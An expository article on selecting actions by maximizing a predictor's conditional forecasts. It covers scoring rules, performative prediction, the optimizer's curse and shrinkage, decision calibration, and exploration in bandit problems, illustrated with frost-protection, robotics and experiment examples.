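# Choosing actions by maximizing an AI predictor's conditional forecasts

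## Using conditional forecasts to choose an action

Some decision-making systems have two separate parts. A trained model, called the predictor, forecasts what would follow from each available action, and a simple rule then selects the action with the most favorable forecast. For example, a robot arm's software can predict the results of several thousand possible movements and carry out the one whose predicted result is closest to a target picture. A company can use the same method to set a price if it collects forecasts of next year's sales under each of two prices and charges the one with the higher forecast.

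Separating the predictor from the rule that chooses actions has practical advantages. Developers can train and grade the predictor like any other forecaster, and a separate formula, which people write and can change, defines a good result. Some researchers in AI safety have also hoped that a machine that only answers questions about the future would be less dangerous than one trained to act. But because the rule chooses the action with the highest forecast, it can choose one whose forecast is high by mistake. Only the forecast for the chosen action can then be checked against what happens.

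Decision markets are one of the origins of this arrangement. *Decision Markets with Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes them as markets in which experts predict the effects of each possible action, and a decision maker reviews the predictions and selects an action. Early designs paid the experts based on scores for their reports. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, later developed a version in which the experts trade securities for the same expected payoff.

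In AI safety, the idea goes back to "Oracle AI", a proposal that Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed in 2012. It would restrict a highly capable system to making predictions so that it does not pursue goals on its own. A related proposal, "Tool AI", would work out and display the options and leave people to act, though people dispute whether it is still just a tool once a rule acts on its output. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more recent version called "Scientist AI", which joins a model that generates theories to explain its data to a component that answers questions with explicit probabilities. One intended use is as a guardrail that would estimate the probability of harm from another AI's proposed action and block the action if the risk is higher than people will tolerate. The guardrail would apply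 a threshold rather than search for the best action, but it needs the same kind of forecast.

Robotics researchers arrived at this approach through work on planning. They train a world model, which predicts the next states of an environment from its current state and an action. A planner then uses the model to simulate possible movements before the robot moves.

### The formal setup

Write $a$ for an action and $y$ for an outcome. A conditional forecast $F(y \mid a)$ is a probability distribution over outcomes given that someone takes action $a$. A utility function $U(a,y)$ gives a number for how good outcome $y$ is after action $a$. The argmax rule takes the action with the highest expected utility under the forecast:

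$$a_F = \arg\max_a \sum_y U(a,y)\,F(y \mid a)$$

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this setup, with an integral in place of the sum to cover continuous outcomes as well.

A fruit grower faces a night of frost. An undamaged crop is worth $100,000, a damaged crop $60,000, and a lost crop nothing. The grower can do nothing, run sprinklers for $5,000, or light heaters for $20,000.

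| Action | No damage | Some damage | Crop lost | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 | 68.0 |
| Run sprinklers | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 5 | 77.0 |
| Light heaters | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 20 | 74.8 |

For the sprinklers, the sum is 0.70 × 100 + 0.20 × 60 + 0.10 × 0 − 5 = 77. The rule therefore selects the sprinklers, even though the heaters are more likely to save the crop. If fuel became cheaper and the heaters cost 15, their total would be 79.8 and the rule would select them instead, with no change in any forecast. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) shows with a trained model that choices can also change while the predictor stays the same, when the decision rule is changed from one that aims at accuracy to one that aims at a favoured outcome.

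A change in the forecasts can change the choice just as easily. If the predictor had put the heaters' chances at 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, their total at the original price would have been 77.4, higher than the sprinklers' total. The choice depends only on the order of the totals, so a small error in the forecast for either of the two leading options can change it, but an error that raised all three totals by the same amount would not.

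The rule makes sense only if $F(y \mid a)$ describes the effect of taking the action. In the notation of causal inference, the target is $P(y \mid do(a))$, where "do" means that someone carries out the action rather than just observing it in the records. Confounding makes the forecast differ from this target. For example, if growers lit heaters mainly on the coldest nights, the records will show heaters alongside lost crops, and a predictor that reproduces this pattern will understate the benefit of heaters.

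### Scoring a forecaster

Grading a predictor, or paying a human forecaster, requires a scoring rule, which is a function $S(F,y)$ that assigns a number to the forecast $F$ once the outcome $y$ is known. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the distribution $P$ maximizes their expected score by reporting $P$, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

The two standard scoring rules are the Brier score and the log score. For a yes-or-no event, with $y=1$ if it happens and $y=0$ if it doesn't, and $f$ the stated probability that it will, the Brier score is $-(f-y)^2$. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of an undamaged crop is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 has an expected Brier score of −0.21, and exaggerating to 0.9 lowers it to −0.25. The corresponding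 expected log scores are about −0.61 and −0.76. The log score is harsher at the extremes, since a forecast of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity, while the worst possible Brier score is −1.

The expected Brier score splits into two parts. If the true probability is $p$, it equals

$$-(f-p)^2 - p(1-p)$$

The first part measures the forecaster's error and is zero when the report is honest and well informed. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, which the forecaster is usually assumed to be unable to change. Boeken and colleagues point out that John McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, as a condition that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the event. When a forecast selects the action, it can also change the second part, which can give the forecaster a reason to misreport.

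### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A navigation app forecasts that a small country road is the fastest way home from a concert. Thousands of drivers see the forecast and take the road, which jams and makes the forecast wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses this as one of its guiding examples of performative prediction, in which making a prediction changes the thing predicted. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where "I promise" is a performative utterance because saying it makes the promise.

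In such situations, Boeken and colleagues define a correct forecast as one that matches the distribution of outcomes after it is announced: $F = P(Y \mid do(F))$. Such a forecast may not exist. In their simplified example, Covid-19 cases are always low with social distancing and always high without it, and policymakers order distancing whenever the forecast probability of high cases is above one half. If the forecaster announces 0.9, policymakers order distancing and cases stay low. If the forecaster announces 0.2, they do nothing and cases are high. No probability the forecaster could announce would be correct, even if the forecaster understood the epidemic perfectly.

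Forecasting the outcome of each possible decision avoids the problem of a forecast changing the outcome it predicts. Suppose the forecaster gives the probability of many cases as 1 without distancing and 0 with it. The policymakers compare the two forecasts and order distancing, and cases stay low, as forecast. Had they not ordered it, the other forecast would have been right. The announcement affects the outcome only through the decision, which each forecast already takes as given. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) similarly explains that a prediction affects the outcome through the response to it, so conditioning on the response removes the effect. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change makes forecasts of this form when it projects global temperatures under several scenarios of air pollution.

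Boeken and colleagues also prove that, if we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the action blocks every causal path from the forecast to the outcome. Otherwise, a correct forecast may still exist, but only by luck. In the Covid example, a frightening forecast for "no distancing" might keep people at home without any order. The forecast would then affect the outcome independently of the policymakers' decision, and there could again be no correct forecast to give.

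If a bank's model rates a customer as risky, the bank may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that forecasting default separately for each interest rate could address this effect. But customers also change their payment patterns because they know the model exists, and conditioning on the interest rate doesn't account for that.

Even where conditioning works, only part of the forecast can be checked against what happens. After the policymakers order distancing, the low case count matches the forecast for distancing, but the forecast for no distancing remains untested. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of correctness. A conditional forecast is observationally correct if it is right for every action that can occur once the forecast has been issued, and counterfactually correct if it is right for the actions that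 will not occur. A forecast can be observationally correct without being counterfactually correct.

### Where the predictor's data come from

A developer can train the predictor on a fixed store of past data. Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot model introduced in *V-JEPA 2* (2025), learned from under 62 hours of video of a table-top robot arm that people controlled remotely. The clips were not labeled with the task or whether the attempt succeeded. The model learned to use the frames so far, the arm's position and the next action to predict a numerical description of the next frame. *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger successor, with predictors of up to 8 billion parameters trained on 6,692 hours of recorded action from 23 public datasets and 12 kinds of robot. These recordings existed before the predictors did, so the predictors' forecasts could not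 have influenced them. However, the data contain only what earlier operators and control programs happened to do.

The alternative is to train the predictor on the results of its own decisions. The developer trains a model, deploys it, collects the resulting data and trains again. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this cycle for ordinary, unconditional forecasts, where each new model shifts the data and so becomes out of date. Under favourable conditions, the cycle settles on a model that fits the data resulting from its own use, though this may not be the model with the lowest overall error.

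In theory, conditional forecasts do better here. Boeken and colleagues show that if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and every action has some chance of being chosen, one round of retraining yields a correct forecast and later rounds don't change it. The result assumes ample data and a model flexible enough to fit the true relationship. But the argmax rule doesn't give every action a chance of being chosen. It always takes the same action in a given situation, so the new data contain nothing about the others.

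### Finding the highest forecast

The grower can list three ways to protect an orchard and compute the total for each, but a robot has too many possible actions to list. In V-JEPA 2-AC, each action consists of seven continuous numbers for the change in the arm's position, orientation and grip. Even a coarse grid of ten values for each number gives ten million options for a single step, and a useful plan has several steps.

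One solution is to sample some candidate actions and forecast only those. The candidates often come from a policy, a mapping from situations to actions that developers have trained separately. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives the system GPC as a clear example. GPC leaves an existing robot policy unchanged and uses a world model to rank and refine the policy's proposals while the robot is operating. The quality of the choice then depends on the proposals as well as the forecasts, since the rule cannot pick a good movement that isn't among the candidates.

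Selection can also involve more than picking the candidate with the best total. The robot system in *D-JEPA* (2026) has separate stages for prediction, selection and control. Its selection stage applies a learned correction that compares the candidates with one another, and the winning sequence of actions then goes to the controller.

Iterative search also uses the forecasts to generate new candidates. The usual algorithm is the cross-entropy method, which *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes in its standard form. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences and runs each through the predictor. It keeps the few with the best predicted results, shifts the sampling distribution towards them, and draws again.

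Zholus and colleagues plan in this way with RoboJEPA. Their predictor outputs a single predicted state for each action sequence, which amounts to a forecast with all its probability on one outcome. The utility is how close that state is to a goal, which the planner encodes from a picture of the desired end state. The planner searches for the sequence with the closest predicted state and repeats the search at every time step. Its settings stayed fixed for each robot, apart from a longer horizon on harder tasks, and success on a real arm rose with the size of the predictor. Only the models with 2 billion parameters or more kept the gripper closed after grasping an object; smaller ones often opened it and dropped the object. So for grasping, lifting and moving objects, better forecasts did lead the same rule to better choices.

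Such a search runs the predictor many times. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) compares a small budget of 5 rounds with 64 samples each to a standard budget of 30 rounds with 300 samples each. Under the standard budget, the robot carries out the plan with the best predicted outcome out of about 9,000, and the predictor's error varies between plans.

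## Why the best-looking forecast tends to be too high

When a predictor's errors vary from plan to plan, the plan with the highest forecast is more likely than the others to be overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that a decision maker who always takes the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

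Write $V_a$ for the estimated expected utility of action $a$, which is the total that the argmax rule computes from the forecast, and $\mu_a$ for the true expected utility. The estimates are unbiased if, for any given true values, each $V_a$ equals $\mu_a$ on average. Let $s$ be the action with the highest estimate and $b$ the action that is truly best. Then $V_s \ge V_b$, because $s$ has the highest estimate, and $\mu_s \le \mu_b$, because $b$ is the best action. Subtracting one from the other gives

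$$V_s-\mu_s \;\ge\; V_b-\mu_b$$

The right side averages zero over the noise, because $b$ is the same action whatever the noise and its estimate is unbiased. The left side therefore averages at least zero, which proves the result. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the proof in this form. It holds for noise distributions of any shape, even if the errors are not independent. The average excess is strictly positive if the noise ever lifts another action's estimate above that of $b$.

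### How large the excess is

Suppose several options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The expected excess is then the expected value of the highest estimate.

| Number of equally good options | Expected excess, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
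| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

Smith and Winkler give the values for up to ten options. The last two values come from the probability density of the highest of $n$ estimates, $n\,F(v)^{n-1}f(v)$, where $f$ is the density of a single estimate and $F$ is its cumulative distribution. If the fruit grower's three options were equally good and each total had an independent error with a standard deviation of $3,000, the highest total would be about $2,550 too high on average.

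The amount by which the best-looking forecast is too high grows slowly with the number of options. A robot's planner compares roughly 9,000 plans under a standard budget. If those plans were equally good and their forecast errors were independent, the excess would be about 3.8 standard deviations of the forecast error. Real plans meet neither condition, and a search also finds systematic errors, so that figure is only a rough guide.

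The chosen option's forecast is too high by the most, on average, when all the options have equal true values. When one option is clearly better than the others, the rule usually picks it, and its estimate is unbiased, so the excess is small. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, but a mistake in the simulation made the excess look too small, so the figures below come from their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

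| Separation $\Delta$ | Expected excess | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a separation of 1, the rule picks the best option almost three times out of four, yet the winning estimate is still too high by half a standard deviation. The original article gave this excess as 0.22, less than half the correct figure.

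Picking the highest estimate creates less upward bias when the options share errors. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, and the highest estimate is 0.5 too high on average. If both estimates always have the same error, choosing between them adds no bias. Smith and Winkler expect errors to be partly shared in practice. For example, several plans for developing an oil field may all rely on one estimate of how much oil is there.

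### Overvaluing the choice and choosing badly

In *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses that the curse is overly optimistic valuation, not bad decisions. His example is a decision tree in which someone first finds out which of several situations they are in and then picks one of two options. Picking the option with the higher estimate is sensible in each situation, but averaging those winning estimates to value the whole tree gives too high a figure. Adding more situations doesn't help, because the winning estimates tend to be too high in all of them. With two equally good options per situation and unit noise, the average is 0.56 too high whether there are ten situations or ten thousand.

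Gelman also notes that the winner's curse in bidding has similar mathematics, since the contractor who submits the lowest bid has probably underestimated the cost. He, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu worked on the decision-tree problem in a paper that appeared a year after Smith and Winkler's.

*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) treats valuing a treatment and choosing one as separate problems for companies that run randomized experiments. If treatment A is truly worth 10 and treatment B is worth 8, but the experiment puts A at 9.5 and B at 11, the company launches B. The estimate of 11 is 3 above B's true value and 1 above A's, and the company loses 2 by not launching A. The overestimate of the launched treatment always equals the sum of the other two differences.

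In their simulations, the uncorrected estimates were best for choosing a treatment. When the treatments were similar, the least biased predictions of the winner's performance came from cross-fitting, which evaluates the winner on data not used to select it. When the treatments differed a lot, the uncorrected estimates were best for prediction too. Corrections also tend to make an estimate more variable, so a company that applies one may no longer be able to tell whether the winner beats its existing product.

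### Shrinking the estimates

If all the estimates are equally noisy, a decision maker can keep the same choice and just expect less from it. Unequal noise can make the choice itself wrong. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before any estimate comes in, and to choose by the result. If the prior is normal with mean $m$ and variance $\tau^2$, and the noise in $V_a$ is normal with variance $\sigma_a^2$, the revised estimate is

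$$\hat\mu_a = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_a^2}\,(V_a-m)$$

The fraction is always below 1, so the formula pulls every estimate towards the prior mean, and the noisiest ones furthest. Statisticians call this shrinkage. With a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, it can reverse a ranking:

| Option | Raw estimate | Standard deviation of noise | Fraction kept | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
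| A | 2.0 | 2 | 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 | 0.8 |

The argmax rule picks A on the raw estimates and B on the revised ones. A's raw estimate is twice B's, but it is so noisy that it provides little information about A.

A reader's comment on the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a similar example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labeled 50, and that label is exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to about 20 coins in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so someone who picks the highest label gets five fewer coins than the box with the exact label holds.

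The revised estimates have no optimizer's curse if the prior and the noise model are correct. Each one is the average true value of an option given all the original estimates. Since the choice depends only on the original estimates, knowing which option was chosen adds no information, and its revised estimate is still right on average.

### Does an ideal Bayesian predictor escape?

A predictor that reasoned as an ideal Bayesian would already have revised its estimates to account for the winner's curse, so its highest forecast would need no discount. The statistician A. P. Dawid argued in 1994 that a Bayesian's conclusions already reflect the data and so need no adjustment for selection. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues proved a version of this in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) and checked it on 10,000 simulated experiments. With the correct prior, the Bayesian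 estimates were right on average even among experiments that had passed a significance test, while the raw estimates were too high.

The argument fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose there are ten options, and the true values and the noise each have a variance of 1. The highest raw estimate averages about 2.18, and the correct formula halves it to 1.09. If the predictor's prior has a variance of 4 instead, it multiplies the estimate by only 0.8, and the forecast is 1.74, which is 0.65 too high. Using the correct prior but assuming a noise variance of 0.25 gives the same excess. A prior variance of 0.25 with the correct noise variance would make the forecast 0.65 too low.

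In these cases, the ranking of the options doesn't change, but it can change when mistakes about the noise differ between options. If the predictor assumed that A's estimate in the table above was as precise as B's, it would shrink A's estimate only to 1.6, and the rule would choose A, whose true value averages 0.4.

Mudd and colleagues also simulated cases where the prior was wrong. Ordinary shrinkage became less accurate as the average true effect moved away from the zero assumed by the prior. When a few true effects were far larger than the normal prior allowed for, ordinary shrinkage could be less accurate than no shrinkage.

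How the data arose also matters. If a company tests many different product changes and launches the ones that do well, a correct prior is enough. If it tests one change many times and keeps only the successful tests, the analysis must also model that selection. More basically, Ben-Haim questions where the decision maker is supposed to get the probability distributions that the Bayesian repair requires. So the objection is sound for an ideal predictor, but it gives little assurance about a trained one unless someone has checked that predictor's forecasts on the options it led people to choose.

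A company with a long record of experiments can estimate the prior from that record. Mudd and colleagues at Meta did this and tested the result on 167 of the company's online experiments, each of which Meta had repeated with a new sample. They compared each original estimate with the result of the repeat, measuring effects as the average outcome with the change divided by the average outcome without it.

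| Estimate | Average absolute error against the repeat |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.00128 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 0.00112 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 0.00101 |

Ordinary shrinkage cut the error by about 12%, but it lowered the winners' estimates too much. The hybrid method, which cut the error by about 21%, shrinks extreme estimates less. For example, with a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance and noise variance of 1, ordinary shrinkage turns an estimate of 10 into 5, while the hybrid method turns it into about 9.6. The hybrid method suits a company whose experiments occasionally find a very large effect, but it would work badly where the noise is occasionally very large.

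These figures support shrinkage in practice, but they don't isolate the optimizer's curse. The average absolute error includes underestimates as well as overestimates, along with the noise in the repeats. The researchers were also testing their own method.

### Calibration after selection

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as its forecasts imply. For example, 70% of the events to which it gives a probability of 0.7 occur. A forecaster can be calibrated overall and still be overconfident about the options that the rule selects.

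Suppose a predictor gives both sprinklers and heaters a 0.7 chance of saving the grower's crop. In trials on 100 nights each, sprinklers save the crop 60 times and heaters 80 times. The total is 140 out of 200, or 70%, so the forecasts are calibrated. But because the two forecasts are equal, the rule picks the cheaper sprinklers every time, and the grower saves the crop on 60% of nights instead of the forecast 70%.

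The highest forecast can be too high on average even when the forecasts for each action are calibrated separately. For example, a company has two plans for launching a product. Both will succeed if demand is strong and fail if it is weak, and strong and weak demand are equally likely. Each plan has its own survey, which is right about demand 80% of the time, and the two surveys' errors are independent. The forecast for a plan is 0.8 after a favorable survey and 0.2 after an unfavorable one, so each plan's forecasts are calibrated. The company chooses the plan with the higher forecast. At least one survey is favorable 66% of the time, so the chosen plan's forecast averages about 0.60, but the launch succeeds only half the time. A predictor that used both surveys for both plans would avoid this excess. For instance, it would forecast 0.5 for both plans when the surveys disagreed.

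*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how much an accurate model can overestimate the outcome of the action it is used to choose. In one version of the paper's main example, the outcome rises steadily with the dose of a treatment, reaches 100 at a dose of 0.99, and then falls to zero at a dose of 1. A straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data spread evenly over the doses, predicts 99.5 times the dose. Its typical error is only about 6 points, and its average prediction is almost exactly right. But the dose with the highest forecast is 1, where the forecast is 99.5 and the outcome is zero. Fitting a second model to fresh data to check the choice doesn't help, because the second model is the same line.

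Bastani and colleagues also simulated a program that assigns refugees to cities, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. A standard method that evaluated the assignments with the same predictive model used to choose them still estimated employment gains of around 60%. Published studies of real refugee matching used similar methods and reported gains of 22% to 75%. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false. One of the teams behind those studies has since developed estimates that don't rely on a model to predict the outcomes of assignments that were never made.

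This practice is common in at least one field. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers from the past decade in *Management Science* that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. Fifty-three measured the improvement with a model, and 35 of those used the same model they had used to choose the decision. Twenty-five defended the result by citing the model's accuracy.

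### Decision calibration

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, propose checking the forecasts separately for each decision that they lead to. Let $\hat p(X)$ be the forecast for a case with features $X$, $Y$ the actual outcome, and $\delta$ the rule that turns a forecast into an action. The forecasts are decision-calibrated if, for every action $a$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p(X)-Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{\delta(\hat p(X))=a\}\big]=0$$

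The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the rule takes action $a$ and 0 otherwise, so the forecasts must be right on average among the cases where the rule takes that action. The condition must hold for the best-response rule of every decision maker in a specified group, such as everyone who chooses among three actions. It guarantees that their average loss will equal the loss they compute from the forecasts, and that they would do no better by following the rule of anyone else in the group.

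Full calibration would provide the same guarantees for everyone. It requires that whenever the forecaster gives a particular list of probabilities, the outcomes occur in those proportions. But the number of possible lists can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and so can the data needed to check them. Decision calibration needs far less data because it checks only one group of cases per action.

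The algorithm searches for the decision rule whose groups have the largest average errors. It then shifts each group's forecasts by that group's average error, and repeats until no rule has an error above a set tolerance. In principle, this never increases the forecasts' overall squared error.

Zhao and colleagues tested the algorithm on a neural network that classifies photographs of skin lesions into seven conditions. In one example, a hospital decides whether to treat each patient. Before the correction, the hospital's losses were generally much greater than the forecasts implied, but afterwards they almost matched the forecasts. In tests with 500 randomly generated loss functions and three possible actions, about five rounds of correction were enough. The decisions improved only slightly. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the benefits were smaller with 1,000 categories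 and the method was more prone to overfitting.

The guarantee covers averages over many cases, so it doesn't apply to any particular patient. It also doesn't make forecasts informative. A forecaster who gives every patient the population average is decision-calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whom to treat. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) also distinguishes calibration from accuracy.

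Later work covers more kinds of decision maker. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) measures miscalibration by the payoff that a decision maker loses by trusting the forecasts as they stand. In one of its examples, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 40%. If getting wet lowers the payoff by 1 and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 0.3, someone who trusts the forecast takes the umbrella on those days and loses 0.3, when leaving it at home would lose 0.2 on average. Someone for whom carrying the umbrella lowers the payoff by 0.5 would leave it at home either way, so trusting the forecast doesn't reduce their payoff. The measure is the largest loss from trusting the forecasts over all such decisions.

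*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) adds a check that, together with decision calibration, rules out gains from systematically replacing one action with another. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) looks for versions of decision calibration that work for risk-averse decision makers, whose losses are not simple averages over the outcomes.

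In the skin-lesion and umbrella examples, the action doesn't affect what is being forecast. The patient has the same condition whether or not the hospital treats it, so one diagnosis shows how good either decision would have been. But in the frost example, the outcome depends on the action, so records from nights with sprinklers can correct only the sprinkler forecasts.

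## Forecasts for actions that are rarely or never taken

A predictor can be accurate on average and still be badly wrong about an action that is rare in its training data. Suppose the fruit grower has records of 1,000 frosty nights and lit heaters on 10 of them. Those 10 nights are 1% of the records, so the forecasts for them could all be far off while the average error stayed low. If the argmax rule selects heaters every night, the grower depends entirely on the forecasts for lighting heaters.

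### Coverage

Let $q(a)$ be the share of past records with action $a$, and $\pi(a)$ the share of future decisions in which the rule takes it. Let $e(a)$ be the average error of the forecasts for $a$, on a measure that is never negative, such as squared error. Then

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,e(a)=\sum_a \frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\,q(a)\,e(a)\;\le\;\Big(\max_a \frac{\pi(a)}{q(a)}\Big)\sum_a q(a)\,e(a)$$

The left side is the error on the actions the rule takes, and the last sum is the average error on past data. The error on chosen actions can therefore exceed the average error by a factor of up to the largest ratio between the two frequencies.

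The grower used heaters on 1% of the recorded nights, and the rule chooses them on every new night, so the ratio is 100. Suppose the forecast probabilities have an average squared error of 0.002, or a typical error of about 4.5 percentage points. In the worst case, the forecasts for the other 990 nights are perfect, and the heater forecasts have an average squared error of 0.2, or a typical error of about 45 percentage points. If the rule chose heaters on a fifth of nights, the ratio would be 20. For an action that never appears in the records, $q(a)$ is zero, and the average error doesn't limit how wrong the forecast can be.

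An action can be common in the records overall but missing from some situations. The grower may have lit heaters on many calm nights but never on a windy one. Plans with several steps are even harder to cover. If past operators had a 50% chance of taking the required step at each point, independently of their other choices, only about one record in 1,024 would contain a ten-step plan in full.

A predictor may do better than the worst case by learning from similar actions, but a low average error doesn't show that it has. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with three small, older language models. The models predicted how 59,508 people in 62 countries responded in an experiment with 11 interventions on climate attitudes and behavior. The researchers chose the prompt with the lowest error on people who had received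 no intervention, and it made the estimated effects less accurate in 8 of 9 comparisons. In the worst of these, the error in the estimated effect on behavior rose from 8 to 44 percentage points. A different prompt, which this test didn't consistently favor, made the estimated effects more accurate in 8 of 9 comparisons.

### How a better action gets locked out

If the system keeps learning from its own decisions, it gets data only on the actions it takes. It tries the actions it overrates and corrects those forecasts from the results, but its forecasts for the actions it underrates stay wrong because it doesn't try them.

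For example, action A succeeds 60% of the time, and there are so many records of it that its forecast barely moves. Action B succeeds 70% of the time, but the records contain only five trials of it. The predictor forecasts each action's past success rate. The probability that B had two successes or fewer is

$$0.3^5+5(0.7)(0.3)^4+10(0.7)^2(0.3)^3\approx 0.163$$

B's forecast is then 40% or lower, so the rule takes A. A continues to succeed about 60% of the time, as forecast, and B gets no further trials. The rule may never take B again, although B is better.

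That 16% covers only the cases in which the rule rejects B immediately. If B starts with three or more successes, its record can fall below 60% later, and the rule then stops choosing it. With A's forecast fixed at 60% and an unlimited number of decisions, the rule abandons B for good about 51% of the time, even if it chooses B whenever the forecasts are tied.

Overrating an action does much less harm than underrating it. Suppose B's true success rate is 50%, but it succeeded in four of its first five trials. Under the rule, the system chooses B, and on average B's record falls below 60% after another 12 to 16 trials. Choosing B over A during those trials loses one or two successes. If B instead succeeds 70% of the time and the system wrongly abandons it, the system loses one success in every ten decisions for as long as it runs.

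In the terms of Boeken and colleagues, the forecasts after a lock-in can be observationally correct but not counterfactually correct. Because B's forecast is low, B is not chosen, so no one can discover that the forecast is too low.

Researchers study this problem as a "bandit", a repeated choice among options in which the chooser sees only the result of the option taken. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains that the lock-in comes from this partial feedback. If the system saw every option's result after each decision, it could keep taking the option with the best record, because it would still get new data on all the others.

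When two options have similar success rates, adding initial data may only slowly reduce the risk that the rule never takes the better one. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues studied two options that each start with $N_0$ trials in *Bandit Social Learning* (2023). If the success rates differ by less than roughly $1/\sqrt{N_0}$, the probability that the rule never takes the better option after these trials is at least on the order of $1/\sqrt{N_0}$. Increasing the initial trials from 100 to 10,000 therefore lowers this bound only tenfold, provided the options are close enough. A simpler argument for lock-in considers only the case in which the better option fails in every initial trial, which quickly becomes very unlikely as trials are added.

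Lock-in can also occur when the predictor learns about one action from the results of others. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows how the rule can become permanently stuck on a "decoy" action, which is forecast correctly but looks best because the forecasts for better actions are too low. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a nonzero chance of such failure as typical in its summary of recent results.

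*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) found, however, that always taking the best-looking option can outperform standard exploration methods when there are very many options. Early bad luck eliminates some good options, but others almost as good remain. Banihashem and colleagues also cite earlier work in which varied situations lead this rule to take varied actions, providing the missing data without deliberate trials. That work makes strong assumptions, including that rewards have a simple linear form.

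### Deliberate exploration

A system can prevent permanent lock-in by sometimes taking an action that doesn't have the highest forecast. The simplest method is to choose at random in a fixed share of decisions, which can also help keep a forecaster honest. Suppose the share is 5% and the system has learned that B is better than A. It will still take A in 2.5% of decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, it would lose about 25 successes this way, compared with about 1,000 if it had abandoned B from the start.

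Taking actions at random to improve forecasts does much more harm when a bad action can be disastrous. A grower who left the orchard unprotected on a random 5% of frosty nights to improve a forecast could lose a crop.

Other methods concentrate the trials on actions whose forecasts are uncertain. One ranks actions by an upper confidence bound, which is the observed success rate plus a margin. Banihashem and colleagues use the margin $\sqrt{\eta/n_a}$, where $n_a$ is the number of trials of action $a$ and $\eta$ controls the width. Subtracting the same margin gives a lower confidence bound. With $\eta=1$, the true success rate lies between the two bounds with probability at least 73%.

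| Record | Observed success rate | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 6,000 successes in 10,000 trials | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| B: 2 successes in 5 trials | 0.40 | 0 | 0.85 |
| B: 5 successes in 5 trials | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

After two successes in five trials, a rule that used the upper bound would try B again, because 0.85 is higher than 0.61. B's margin shrinks each time B is tried, so the rule would stop favoring B if B kept doing badly. But if $\eta$ stays fixed, bad luck can still lock B out. The standard algorithm, UCB1, therefore widens the margins as the number of decisions grows. Its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, while a lock-in makes the loss grow in proportion to that number.

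Thompson sampling, another standard method, keeps a probability distribution over each action's success rate, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest value. If B's distribution was uniform before its five trials and two of them succeeded, B would have about an 18% chance of being chosen next.

Not every decision needs to include exploration. Banihashem and colleagues prove that if even a small fraction of choosers use the upper bound and everyone sees their results, the others benefit too.

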